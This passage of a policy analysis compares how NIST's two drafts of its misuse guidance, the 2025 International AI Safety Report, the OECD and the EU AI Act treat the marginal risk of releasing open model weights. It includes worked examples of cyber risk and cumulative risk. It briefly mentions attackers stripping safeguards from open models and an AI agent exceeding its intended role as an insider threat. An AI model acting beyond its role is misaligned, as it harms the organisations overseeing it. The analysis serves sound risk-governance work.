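Jung was also wrong to write that NIST mentioned weighing benefits only in a footnote on the last page, and to say, as quoted in TechFreedom's press statement *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models*, that the draft ignores the benefits of open source "altogether". Practice 2.1 also covers benefits, and CDT and Data & Society had noticed them in several places in the draft. But the footnote is where NIST identifies benefits of access to weights in particular. Under Objective 5, where a company decides on release, benefits count only if the company has already allowed for them in its risk tolerance. Because the company sets a threshold for each threat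 profile, one with five profiles could count the same benefit five times, and NIST did not say how to avoid this.

The draft includes useful steps for comparing open and closed release, but it doesn't ask companies to combine them and estimate the difference in harm. Practice 5.1 involves comparing how much access each possible deployment would give an attacker. Jung quoted its example as a warning about open models, although half of it concerns fine-tuning through an API, a weakness of closed models. Under Practice 4.2, testers also find the lowest level of access at which they can misuse the model. Publishing the weights may add little to that threat if an API is enough, but it could add a lot if the testers need the weights.

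The proportionality complaint is stronger. NTIA wanted to avoid restrictions on open models that are "unduly stricter" than those on alternatives with a similar balance of benefits and risks. NIST made safeguards proportionate to the risk of the model itself, without considering the alternatives. Two companies with the same model and the same risk tolerance could then reach different decisions, because only the one that keeps its weights closed can filter requests and block accounts after release. That difference is fair if the filters work. NIST did recommend that companies have good evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it, so weak protections on closed models wouldn't count. But it also admitted that methods for testing safeguards were at an early stage, so it would be hard to tell whether the stricter outcome for open models was justified.

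The most serious omission is that NIST did not say which risk a company should compare with its tolerance. The glossary defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm. Suppose attackers would use a new open model in ten attacks a year, nine of which they would have carried out anyway with an older model. All ten attacks count under the glossary definition, but the comparison in Practice 1.2 includes only the one the model adds and any extra harm it causes in the other nine. If there is no extra harm, a company that tolerates up to five attacks a year could cite NIST either for withholding the model because it is used in ten attacks or for publishing it because it adds only one.

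NTIA and NIST also responded differently to uncertainty. NTIA declined to recommend restrictions while the evidence was limited, whereas NIST advised companies to leave a larger margin of safety when a risk was less certain.

These positions can be reconciled, although Jung claimed otherwise, because the two agencies were advising different people. NTIA considered whether the government should restrict open weights, and NIST described what a careful company might do voluntarily. A government can reasonably leave a decision to companies and still advise them to be careful. The distinction would weaken if the guidance became binding, and SIIA noted that lawmakers had begun to write NIST guidance into statutes, citing Colorado's new AI law. A court or regulator enforcing Objective 5 would then have to decide whether the company should have counted ten attacks or one.

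## NIST's second draft, January 2025

On 15 January 2025, NIST released a second draft of its misuse guidance and invited comments until 15 March. The groups that had asked for a marginal-risk standard got much of what they wanted. In its announcement, NIST listed "Underscoring a Marginal Risk Framework" as one of five main changes, and said other edits would make the guidance more useful to developers of open models. The guidelines are still voluntary and still have seven objectives, but NIST rewrote many of the practices under them and added long appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyberattacks.

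The second draft is clearer than the first about which risk a company should estimate, but vaguer about how much risk is too much, because NIST removed its advice that companies set a limit on risk for each threat.

### Where the term enters

The most important use of the term is in the statement of scope, where NIST wrote that the document applies to the "additional or novel misuse risk" that a model introduces, "i.e., the marginal risk", and cited NTIA's report and the Kapoor paper in a note. If ten attacks used a company's model and only one would not have happened without it, the first draft didn't make clear whether the company should count all ten or only that one. The scope statement indicates that it should count the one, plus any extra harm the model caused in the other nine.

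NIST did not extend this to the glossary, where the definition of misuse risk still has no baseline. The practices on measurement and release refer to "misuse risk" throughout, and the natural reading is that the scope statement governs all of these practices. A company could still cite the glossary to justify counting all ten attacks, but its case would be weaker than before.

Under Practice 1.3, a company assesses each threat profile by estimating how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. NIST advises the company to account for what attackers already have, "such as existing models or other digital tools", and to assess the model's marginal risk against that baseline. In the accompanying note, NIST cites the Kapoor paper again, along with Mouton and colleagues' 2024 RAND red-team study of biological attacks.

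The first draft had already recommended comparing a model with an attacker's alternatives, without using the term "marginal risk". The second draft expands that advice and recommends that the company consider what attackers want and can do, how well society is prepared to defend itself, and where the company's own estimate is uncertain. Together with the threat profiles, now in Practice 1.2, this covers most of the six steps in the Kapoor paper. In the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST also suggests considering how AI models might strengthen existing defences, a topic for which the first draft had no specific practice.

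NIST recommends revising these estimates when the wider situation changes. This makes sense because every new release changes the baseline of existing tools. However, a developer that has already published its weights cannot undo the release after revising its estimate.

NIST suggests that companies compare their past risk predictions with what happened after similar models were released, where they can get that information. These comparisons could be valuable, because a few years of records would show whether developers tend to underestimate marginal risk.

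### Measuring what a model adds

Part of Appendix C, a table of testing methods, separates absolute from relative results. An absolute result comes from a test close enough to real misuse to interpret on its own, as when a model finds and exploits flaws in real software. A relative result only compares a model with another model or with people. NIST gives the example of two models attempting the same capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden "flag". If one model does much better, it is probably more useful to an attacker, but the scores don't measure how much damage either model could do.

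Neither kind of result is the same as marginal risk. The test on real software shows what the model can do, but attackers might have been able to do the same without it. To estimate added risk this way, a tester needs two results, one with the model and one without, as in an uplift study. The puzzle comparison includes a baseline, but it measures ability, so someone still has to work out what a ten-point lead means for actual break-ins. NIST recommends combining such scores with other evidence about how dangerous the older model is.

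In Appendix D, on chemical and biological misuse, NIST uses the term "counterfactual effect" for the marginal increase in risk beyond "baseline capabilities". The effect varies between attackers, because someone who would probably have succeeded anyway gains little from a model. Companies would decide which scenarios to study closely based on this effect, the severity of the harm and the likelihood that models will help people past a particular barrier. NIST says access to a model could add risk by bringing in more attackers, raising their success rate or increasing the harm they do.

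The appendix also gives detailed advice on uplift studies. NIST recommends control groups and enough participants to rule out an effect large enough to be worrying. The interim international report had warned that a small study can easily miss a real effect, and NIST's advice would largely fix that. NIST also suggests looking closely at participants who do unusually well, because a model that barely changes the average might still help a few people a lot. But NIST does not say how large an effect is worrying, so two companies could draw different conclusions from the same result.

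Many developers would not need detailed threat profiles, which NIST says are mainly necessary when a model may let malicious actors do more than they already can. Otherwise, NIST says, a simpler method is usually enough, such as comparing the model with a proxy model. It considers this especially valuable for organisations with limited resources, which probably include many developers of open models.

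In NIST's example of a proxy comparison, laboratory studies have found that the proxy, model A, provides "sufficient uplift" on a dangerous task. Model B's developer finds that it scores significantly lower than A on related questions, and might conclude that B's risk is manageable. The scores alone don't justify this conclusion, because a model weaker than A could still give real help. B adds little risk only if attackers can already use A for the same purpose. If A is a closed model with working filters and B is an open one, B may be the first model from which attackers can actually get such help. If the studies had found that A gave no meaningful help, B's lower score would be much better evidence that its risk is manageable. NIST asks only that the proxy be widely used and well understood.

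The advice in Appendix E, on cyberattacks, is a bit more careful. NIST compares a new model with publicly available models on capture-the-flag challenges, and treats a lower score as "some evidence" that the new model is unlikely to be much better at finding real vulnerabilities. It recommends checking with several independent experts how the challenges relate to real attacks, and suggests recording or equalising what each model costs to run, since a model often does better with more attempts or longer reasoning.

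### The cyber example

Appendix E also has the draft's one worked calculation of marginal risk. NIST starts from the harm that a category of cyberattack already causes each year. This figure should include indirect losses, such as lost revenue while systems are down, and spending on defence. The company then estimates how its model would change the figure. A model could help attackers through automation (each attacker makes more attempts), attainment (more attempts succeed) or accessibility (more people make attempts).

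Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20% of the time an attack requires. An attack that used to take ten hours now takes eight, so an attacker who works 40 hours a week can carry out five attacks instead of four, or 1.25 times as many (1/0.8). If each attack does as much harm as before, total harm also rises to 1.25 times the baseline, and the marginal risk is the increase, 0.25 of the baseline. For a kind of attack that costs its victims $400 million a year (an invented figure), the model would add $100 million a year.

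If a model saves a fraction *f* of the time, the added risk is 1/(1 − *f*) − 1 times the baseline risk. This is larger than *f*, and the gap grows quickly as *f* rises. Only the first row of the table below is NIST's own example.

| Share of attack time automated | Number of attacks, compared with before | Added risk, as a multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 0.25 |
| 50% | 2 times | 1 |
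| 80% | 5 times | 4 |
| 90% | 10 times | 9 |

A small error in the first column therefore matters little for a weak model and a lot for a strong one. Raising the estimate from 20% to 25% increases the added risk from 0.25 to 0.33 times the baseline. Raising it from 90% to 95% increases the added risk from 9 to 19 times the baseline.

NIST's calculation assumes that attackers lose no time to the automated task and spend all the time they save on further attacks. NIST warns that even simple effects like this one are unlikely to be linear. Attackers may already have chosen the easiest targets, so extra attempts would succeed less often and the added risk would be below 0.25. Or easier attacks may attract more attackers, which would push the added risk above 0.25. NIST advises companies to work out whether such effects raise or lower the risk and correct for them, but it doesn't explain how,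 and it admits there is no consensus on the best way to model these risks.

The answer also depends on whether the baseline includes other AI models. Suppose an attack took ten hours before AI, existing models have cut this to 8.5 hours, and a new model would cut it to eight. Attacks would rise by 25% from their level before AI (10/8 = 1.25), but by only about 6% from their level just before the new release (8.5/8 ≈ 1.06). NIST's method calls for the second comparison, because it starts from current harm. A company has to use the same date for its cost figures and its estimate of time saved, or it will mix the two comparisons.

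NIST gives a separate formula for rare attacks with very large consequences. Scaling up a yearly average works badly when most years have no such attack, so a company would multiply the attack's impact by the *increase* in its likelihood. If an attack would cost $10 billion and the model raises its yearly chance from 1.0% to 1.2%, the added risk is $10 billion × 0.002, or $20 million a year.

These figures are also invented, and nobody can measure the 0.2-point increase directly. NIST suggests combining estimates from several independent experts or drawing on case studies of major past attacks. One expert might put the increase at 0.05 points, for which the formula gives $5 million, and another at a full point, for which it gives $100 million. NIST encourages companies to publish their methods and, where possible, their results, so that outside experts can challenge the assumptions.

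### What replaced the thresholds

In the first draft, NIST advised companies to define an unacceptable level of risk for each threat profile and stay below it. In the second, it advises them to choose mitigations for each dangerous capability they expect and explain why those mitigations are adequate. NIST also changed several other practices in the second draft.

| Subject | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
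|---|---|---|
| Planning (Practice 2.1) | Set a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match expected capabilities with mitigations |
| Benefits (Practice 2.1) | Weigh them against misuse risks when setting thresholds | Consider the costs and benefits of mitigations |
| Theft (Practice 3.2) | Adjust or halt development until the risk is within the thresholds | Adjust or halt development if the risk rises, until it is adequately managed |
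| Release (Practice 5.3) | Modify, delay or cancel if the risk is too high | Modify or delay if the risk is too high |
| Margin of safety (Practice 5.3) | A gap between estimated risk and the company's tolerance | A gap between estimated risk and expected real-world risk |

The change is defensible because estimates of marginal risk are so uncertain that a precise limit could give a false impression of rigour. Schuett and colleagues had raised a similar doubt about the first draft, but NIST did not adopt the capability thresholds they proposed instead.

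The second draft is weaker in one respect, because a company no longer has to commit in advance to a limit on added risk. Suppose a company decided before training that it would accept an added cyber risk of up to 10% of the baseline, and its tests then suggest 25%. Under the first draft, it would have to change, delay or cancel the release, or openly revise its limit. Under the second, it can decide after seeing the result whether it has managed the risk adequately. By then it has paid for the training and has a strong reason to decide that it has.

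NIST removed only some of the references to risk tolerances. The second draft still suggests considering risk in the context of a company's tolerances and calls for a record that a deployment's risks were within them, but none of the recommended practices involves setting those tolerances. The remaining references look like leftovers from the first draft. The Federation of American Scientists had asked for stronger language on halting development, but NIST removed the mention of cancellation from its advice on release.

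The "margin of safety" in the last row is different from marginal risk. Marginal risk is the difference in risk with and without the model, while a margin of safety is an allowance for error in the estimate. A company might estimate that its model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, and leave a margin of 0.05 points. With a tolerance of 0.2 points, the first draft's version would require an estimate of 0.15 or less. Under the second draft, the company should plan as though the model adds 0.15 points, but the draft gives no way to judge whether that is acceptable.

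NIST still recommends a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain. Attackers may find new ways to use a model after release, and NIST points out that a time-limited test can't recreate the experiments that many people will run once they have access. This is a good reason for wide margins on open weights in particular, since the developer can't recall them.

### What the baseline leaves out

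NIST's baseline consists mostly of tools that attackers already have. A closed release of the same new model is not one of them, although the Kapoor paper and NTIA both named closed models as a comparison. In the invented figures used earlier, the open release adds 0.1 percentage points by NIST's method, of which 0.08 come from publishing the weights.

A company could work out the second figure by following NIST's advice, because Practice 5.2 involves assessing the risk of each planned deployment, including how many people would have access and at what level. But NIST does not recommend subtracting the risk of a closed release from that of an open one. A company that finds 0.1 points acceptable can publish the weights without considering how much of that risk it could avoid by keeping them private.

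NIST discusses the permanence of open release separately, in Appendix B. There it suggests deploying a model through an API first to learn about its effects, and repeats its warning that publishing the weights is very hard to reverse. It removed a similar warning from the release practices. NIST also added "if necessary" to the title of the objective on protecting models from unauthorised access, which should reassure readers who thought NIST regarded publishing weights as a security failure.

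NIST's second draft adds practical suggestions, missing from the first, for open models already in circulation. Developers can set up a way for people to report misuse, and work with hosting platforms to deal with versions altered to make misuse easier. They can also watch forums, news reports and security advisories. These measures are useful but modest, because someone running an altered model privately may leave no public trace.

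The marginal-risk test applies to every dual-use foundation model, open or closed, which addresses part of the complaint that NIST treated open developers unfairly. Closed developers can now also argue that their model adds less risk if a similar open model is already available, so safeguards proportionate to that added risk can be weaker. Williams and colleagues later questioned this kind of reasoning. NIST's baseline addresses some of their objections because it covers only the tools available to a particular attacker.

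In the second draft, benefits matter mainly in the choice of mitigations. Keeping the weights private is one possible mitigation, but it has drawbacks, such as reducing independent safety research and preventing local use with confidential data. A company that considered all these drawbacks would come close to weighing risks and benefits as NTIA does. But NIST
removed the first draft's direct advice to weigh benefits against misuse risks. NIST is more explicit in Appendix D, where a table lists the benefits and risks of each type of capability, and NIST suggests tighter access to capabilities with few legitimate uses.

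NIST also sets no limit on how far total risk may rise. Suppose three models are released in turn, and each cuts the time a cyberattack then takes by 20%, raising yearly harm by 25% over the baseline at its release. Each developer would report only that 25% increase, but after the third release yearly harm would be 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.95 times its starting level.

### The second round of comments

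The AI Alliance, which had asked for a marginal-risk standard in the first round, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praised the extra guidance for other companies in the AI supply chain. Three longer comments, from a health-security centre, a civil liberties group and a security think tank, don't mention marginal risk, but some of their requests would make a marginal-risk assessment more reliable.

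Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues (2025) responded for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They welcomed Appendix D but wanted NIST to recommend studies of whether safeguards reduce risk. An uplift study could include several groups of participants, each using a version of the model with a different level of protection.

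Such a study would also help with the comparison that NIST left out. A group using the model without safeguards would show roughly what an attacker could get from published weights, and a group using the protected version would show what a closed release allows. The difference would be some of the best available evidence on what open release adds. It would be incomplete, because attackers may lack the skill to remove safeguards, or may download a version with the safeguards already removed.

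Hanke and colleagues also asked NIST to link the mitigations in the biological appendix to levels of risk or harm. This would restore some of what was lost with the thresholds, because a company would know which protections each level of risk requires. They supported proxy comparisons as a safer alternative to dangerous laboratory tests and wanted NIST to discourage those tests more strongly.

Hanke and colleagues' other main concern was specialised biological AI models, which the draft mostly leaves out. Non-experts find these models hard to use, so a general model that guides people through them could add risk even if it knows little biology itself. A baseline of "alternative tools" can miss this effect because it treats the other tool as a substitute for the new model, when the danger here comes from using both. NIST briefly mentions testing general models together with specialised ones,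 and they wanted it to give this much more weight.

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* calls the second draft "a marked improvement" and welcomes its more robust guidance on weighing a model's benefits against its risks. This praise seems generous, given that NIST had removed its clearest sentence on the subject, although the advice on mitigations and the table in Appendix D address some of the same points.

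The Center for Democracy & Technology mainly asked for independent experts at every relevant stage, including before deployment. A company's employees have an interest in the outcome of a risk assessment, and a marginal-risk estimate leaves them plenty of room for judgement because they can choose the baseline, the proxy model and the expert estimates. The Center also wanted companies to consult social scientists, who know more than engineers about how attackers are likely to behave. It asked NIST to protect users' privacy by encouraging monitoring methods that show the developer only anonymous, aggregated data.

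In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), chief trust officer Steve Kelly proposed a new Practice 6.6. Companies would keep checking how well they detect and respond to misuse, including cases they missed at first, and share what they learn. Over time, this could correct bad estimates of marginal risk as well as bad safeguards. The practice would be much harder for open-weight developers, who see little of how people use their models.

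Kelly also asked NIST to cover AI agents, which act with some independence. He warned that they would blur legal responsibility, and that a model might become an insider threat if it went beyond its intended role. Neither concern fits easily into an analysis of deliberate misuse, in which NIST first identifies a malicious person and then asks what they could do without the model.

### The draft after the comment period

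NIST wrote the guidance partly to carry out Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, five days after NIST released the second draft, but NIST kept the comment period open. The draft also cited the National AI Initiative Act, which the revocation did not affect.

Later in 2025, the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which went on to test individual open-weight models. The change does not seem to have quickly produced a final version of the guidance. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) described the draft as still active as of August 2025, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a company blog.

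It is unclear whether NIST or CAISI had finalised, replaced or withdrawn the guidance by December 2026. NIST last updated its announcement of the second draft on 4 February 2025, while comments were still open. If the guidance is still a draft, a company can follow its method but can't claim to have met a finished NIST guideline. SIIA had worried that lawmakers would write NIST's guidance into statutes, and a draft is a much weaker basis for that.

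## The International AI Safety Report of January 2025

The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, the same month as NIST's second draft. The interim report had put off detailed discussion of open release, but the full report has a section on it. It says that a "high-level consensus" had since formed that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk. It also warns that many small increases in risk could add up to an unacceptable danger.

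### What the writers could and could not do

The report's 96 contributors included a panel with members from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The report summarises scientific evidence and "does not recommend specific policies". It could describe marginal risk as a method, but it could not require any developer or regulator to use it. According to its disclaimer, the report does not represent the views of the governments that supported it.

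Two passages in the International AI Safety Report nevertheless come close to advice. The first says that people "should" evaluate the risks of openness in terms of marginal risk, but the report presents this as a consensus among others. The second says that companies or regulators "must first establish" a threshold of tolerable risk before doing a marginal analysis. This is a condition for using the method properly, and it leaves open whether a government should restrict any weights. The report's closing list of challenges for policymakers includes trading off marginal risks against marginal benefits, and the report adds that there is "no single correct answer" because institutions have different priorities.

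The evidence for the consensus is fairly thin. The *International AI Safety Report* cites three documents from 2024: NTIA's report, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Bateman and colleagues, and *Open Horizons*, by Seger and O'Dell of the British think tank Demos. Seger also co-wrote the Carnegie paper and worked on the *International AI Safety Report* as its "generalist writer". Kapoor and Bommasani, who led the academic paper on marginal risk, were in the writing group too. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes the three documents weaker evidence of wide agreement than three unconnected ones would be.

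People can also easily agree on marginal risk in principle while choosing different baselines. Later in 2025, Williams and colleagues examined how companies compare themselves with competitors and concluded that this version of marginal risk needs significant further analysis before anyone accepts it as a best practice.

### Two definitions

The *International AI Safety Report* defines marginal risk in two slightly different ways. In a box of key terms, it is the additional risk that a general-purpose model or system introduces "compared to a relevant baseline", such as the risk from existing non-AI technology. In the main text, it is the added risk of releasing AI *openly*, compared with alternatives such as closed models or other technologies.

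The definition in the box measures the risk a model adds, whether or not its developer publishes the weights, while the one in the main text measures the risk openness adds, at least when the baseline is a closed model. A model that gives novices real help with cyberattacks and has poor API filters could have a high marginal risk under the first definition and a low one under the second, so a reader could quote the same section to support either conclusion.

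The International AI Safety Report lists seven levels of access to a model, four of which are closed, meaning that nobody outside the developer can download the weights. A developer can keep a model for internal use, offer it only through an app, sell access through an API, or also let API customers fine-tune it. An open release adds the most risk compared with a model that no outsider can use, and probably the least compared with an API that allows fine-tuning. The report does not specify which of these a regulator should use as the baseline. The sensible choice is the kind of access the developer would offer if it kept the weights private, though a regulator might have to take the developer's word for what that is.

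The full report defines openness more clearly than the interim report, which gave Meta's Llama 3 as an example of an "open-source" model. The full report calls Llama 3 "open-weight" and defines an open-source model as one whose licence lets anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. The distinction matters for weighing benefits against risks because many of the risks come from the weights alone, while the full benefits also depend on the licence, the training data and the code. A restrictive licence might stop a hospital from using a model, but a criminal can ignore it, so such a release could carry nearly all the risk of a fully open one with only part of the benefit.

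### The benefits, harms and evidence

Most of the benefits of open weights in the report follow from the cost of training. The computing power to train Google's Gemini cost an estimated $191 million, and the International AI Safety Report cites a projection that the most expensive single model will cost more than $1 billion to train by 2027. Universities, small companies and many governments can't pay that, but they can fine-tune a model that someone else has trained. Outside researchers can also look for faults in more depth if they have the weights.

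The International AI Safety Report draws much less certain conclusions about competition. It cites an estimate that €1 billion invested in open-source software in the EU in 2018 produced €65 billion to €95 billion in economic impact, and suggests that open-weight models under open-source licences might have a similar effect. Applying an estimate for ordinary software to AI models is a big leap, and the figure doesn't show what closed models would have contributed instead. The report also describes how openness could help the largest companies. If a company's open model becomes the industry standard, the company can add other people's improvements to its own products for free and recruit developers who already know its technology. According to the report, open weights are likely to reduce market concentration among companies that build applications, but their effect on concentration among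 companies that train models is uncertain.

The *International AI Safety Report* covers more harms than Kapoor and colleagues did, because it includes accidental harm as well as deliberate misuse. An open model may have biases or security flaws that spread into every product built on it. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for all users at once, whereas the developer of an open model can only publish an update, which users may not install. But many more people can search an open model for flaws, so openness could raise or lower the risk of accidental harm.

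Weaknesses that people find in an open model can also expose weaknesses in closed ones. A study comparing open and closed versions of the same model would miss the resulting harm, because it happens through other companies' models. The academic definition covers the added risk to society as a whole, so it would include this harm, provided the harm is deliberate.

The International AI Safety Report gives two main examples of evidence on marginal risk. Early studies indicated that chatbots from 2023 did not significantly increase biosecurity risks, because people with only internet access found information related to bioweapons at similar rates to people who also had AI. By contrast, several studies found that the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion led to a significant increase in sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

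The biology result provides little evidence about openness, because it compared AI with the internet, not open models with closed ones. The International AI Safety Report says that studies of marginal risk are often called "uplift studies", which blurs the difference between these comparisons. It is also slightly more confident about uplift over the internet than the interim report, which said the extent of any such uplift "remains unclear". The image studies are more relevant to a decision about releasing weights, because the harm followed an actual open release and the services that host closed models can filter requests.

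Later in the section, the International AI Safety Report acknowledges that most current research does not evaluate the marginal risk of open models. Its evidence was also ageing quickly. After writing finished on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced much stronger test results for its o3 model. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, wrote in a note added before publication that there was no information to confirm or rule out major new risks from o3. A finding about chatbots from 2023 was of little use in assessing such a model.

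### Judging a release that nobody can undo

The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that publishing weights is irreversible. According to the report, removing a model from a hosting site is enough to stop many casual malicious users, but not a determined one, because even Llama 3.1 405B, one of the best open models of the time, fits on a USB stick.

They do not include this permanence in their definition of marginal risk, although it affects how an analyst should use the estimate. They note that a model's risks can rise when attackers gain access to stronger models and fall when defences improve. An open developer can't adjust its safeguards in response, so it should consider how much risk the weights might add for as long as people use them. Tse and colleagues made a similar point in 2026, arguing that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm may follow. Their example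 is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can bypass the safeguards.

In January 2025, researchers were working on models that perform worse when someone tampers with the weights, and on ways to publish a model's safe capabilities separately from its dangerous ones. The International AI Safety Report considered these methods immature and said they reduced performance. It also warned policymakers that some rules, such as limits on fine-tuning or a requirement for watermarks that users can't remove, cannot work for open models. Because so few options remain after release, assessment before release matters much more than it does for a closed model.

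### How small additions accumulate

The main objection to marginal risk is that it can justify every step towards an outcome that nobody would have approved at the start. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, after the story of a frog that stays in slowly heating water until it dies. It credits Seger and O'Dell's Demos report, which drew on an expert workshop in June 2024, according to *Open Horizons*, a post about the Demos report by OpenMined, which took part in the workshop.

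Suppose developers release ten models one after another, and each raises the existing risk by 5%. After *n* releases, the risk is 1.05<sup>*n*</sup> times its original level.

| Release | Risk it adds, compared with the level just before | Total increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 5th | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |
| 15th | 5% | 108% |
| 20th | 5% | 165% |

If each release adds 5% to the existing risk, ten releases raise the risk by 63%, and the fifteenth brings it to more than double its original level. Each developer can still truthfully report adding only 5%. That figure already accounts for the fact that attackers would often use one model in place of another, so this overlap is not a reason to dismiss the total.

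The example assumes that defences stay the same. If defenders reduce the risk by 3% after each release, ten releases raise it by only about 20% (1.05 × 0.97, to the tenth power). If they reduce it by 5% each time, the risk ends slightly below its starting level. The report says that stronger defences and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. Risk therefore need not accumulate, but a test that considers one release at a time does not show when defences are falling behind.

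The proposed solution is to set a stable threshold of tolerable risk first and then compare marginal risk with it. Taken literally, this doesn't solve the problem. A regulator could set a permanent limit of 10% on the risk each release may add, and all ten models in the example would pass. The regulator also has to keep the baseline fixed or limit the total.

With a fixed baseline, every developer compares the risk after its release with the risk on the same starting date. If the limit is 25% above the starting level, the first four models pass because together they raise the risk by about 22%, and the fifth fails because it brings the increase to 28%. A cap on total risk would work similarly but set an absolute limit, such as a maximum yearly chance of attack. The fixed baseline is easier to use because it requires only a comparison with the past, but it would allow the starting level of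 risk even if that was already too high.

The starting date could be 2023, which *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* uses as its example of a fixed baseline. The paper also recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum treats the choice between fixed and moving baselines as an open question that companies might settle together.

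A fixed baseline also helps with a problem Williams and colleagues raise, that standards can fall suddenly as well as gradually. If one company released a model with weak safeguards, several competitors might cite it as the new baseline and weaken theirs at the same time. If the baseline is a past date, the first company's release leaves the others less room to weaken their safeguards.

This can seem unfair to the fifth company. Its model adds the same 5% as the first company's, but the regulator blocks it because of what four other companies did. Blocking it also leaves the existing risk unchanged, since attackers keep the weights they have downloaded. A regulator could ask closed developers to tighten their safeguards to offset the risk from a new model, but it can't recall published weights. Better defences are the main way to reduce the share of the risk that comes from older open models.

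One developer can't enforce a shared limit on its own. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* calls marginal reasoning "anti-cooperative" because developers should be coordinating to avoid building any AI with unacceptable risks. On this view, a company that points to its rivals' models makes coordination harder. This is a good argument against letting companies use marginal risk as an excuse, but a weaker one against measuring marginal risk. A group of developers with a shared limit would still need to know how much of that limit each release would use.

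The warning about accumulation appears again in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### The OECD primer

In August 2025 the OECD published *AI Openness*, a guide for governments. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group linked to the OECD, had approved it in June. Seger had drafted an earlier version. The guide's section on marginal risk cites the January report and repeats its "boiling frog" warning.

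The OECD's definition is close to the academic one. The OECD compares the effects of releasing weights with those of closed models or existing technology, and recommends considering what would happen without the release. It cites Kapoor and colleagues for this counterfactual comparison and for the argument that interventions should be proportionate to the risk, but leaves out their six steps. It lists benefits and risks in general terms and does not work through the existing danger, the available defences and the remaining uncertainty for any particular threat.

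Some items on the list do compare open with closed release. For example, the OECD notes that customers can also fine-tune some closed models, but the provider can inspect their training data and may catch malicious use. It adds that fine-tuning an open model generally takes more expertise than using a ready-made service. Other items have no baseline. The OECD says that small open models can help criminals automate phishing, but doesn't say how much they add to the phishing tools or closed models that criminals already have.

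The OECD's list of risks is also wider than the academic one. It covers copyright violations, privacy, and unpredictable behaviour by AI agents as well as deliberate misuse. The OECD describes misuse in biology and chemistry as still speculative and the evidence as inconclusive.

The OECD differs most from Kapoor and colleagues in giving marginal benefits equal standing with marginal risks. It advises developers to consider whether the benefits outweigh the risks in a given context, and what society might lose if they don't release the weights. This is closer to NTIA's approach.

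The OECD's own example can credit open release with a benefit that comes from AI in general. It says that if an open-weight model makes content creation more productive than "traditional methods", the marginal benefit is an argument for open release. But a closed model might raise productivity just as much. The OECD partly corrects this by suggesting that decision-makers look for other ways to get the same benefits, and for ways to reduce the risks without withholding the weights. A developer that followed this advice would have to consider giving researchers secure access to a closed model before claiming safety research as a benefit of publication.

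The OECD is more cautious than the January report about relying on marginal comparisons. It calls them "just one approach to risk assessment" and says other baselines may sometimes be more appropriate. It worries that developers will compare each model with an increasingly permissive baseline, and recommends a "more holistic and adaptive" framework. It does not say what this framework would contain, who would check the developers' judgements or how much total risk would be too much. The January report is more specific, since it at least makes a stable threshold a condition of the analysis.

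In a later paper on openness, the OECD covered only the benefits and left the risks for future research, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*. Governments comparing the two can use that paper for the benefits, but they will need evidence on the risks from elsewhere.

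## The EU AI Act and the drafting of its Code of Practice, 2024 to 2025

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Unlike NIST's drafts and the international reports, it is binding law. It places extra duties on developers who put the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market, whether or not they publish the weights. Between November 2024 and July 2025, independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how developers can meet those duties. The final version of the Code's safety chapter contains two relative tests. The one on protecting weights from theft uses marginal-risk reasoning, although the chapter does not contain the term "marginal risk".

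### What counts as systemic risk

The extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Samwald, Bengio and colleagues reprint the Act's definition in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

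A lawyer could read "specific to" as a counterfactual test. Under that reading, if people can do the same harm with a web search or a much weaker model, the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and the extra duties wouldn't cover it. NTIA similarly counted a risk only if it was greater than the risk from smaller models and non-AI tools.

But the definition works mainly as a capability test. A new model that only matches the best existing ones has high-impact capabilities, just as the first model to reach that level did. The new model might add very little risk in a marginal analysis with existing models as the baseline, but it is still fully in scope under the Act.

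Samwald and colleagues also name four risks that every developer in scope has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer can't skip one of these by arguing that its model adds nothing to the risk. So the counterfactual question applies at most to a type of risk, not to each model or release.

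Some of the descriptions do imply a comparison. The risks from weapons and cyberattacks include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, which only makes sense relative to an earlier level. The drafters didn't specify whether that level is the one before modern AI or the one just before the model's release. Almost any strong model lowers the barriers compared with the period before modern AI, but one that resembles its predecessors may not lower them at all compared with the period just before its release.

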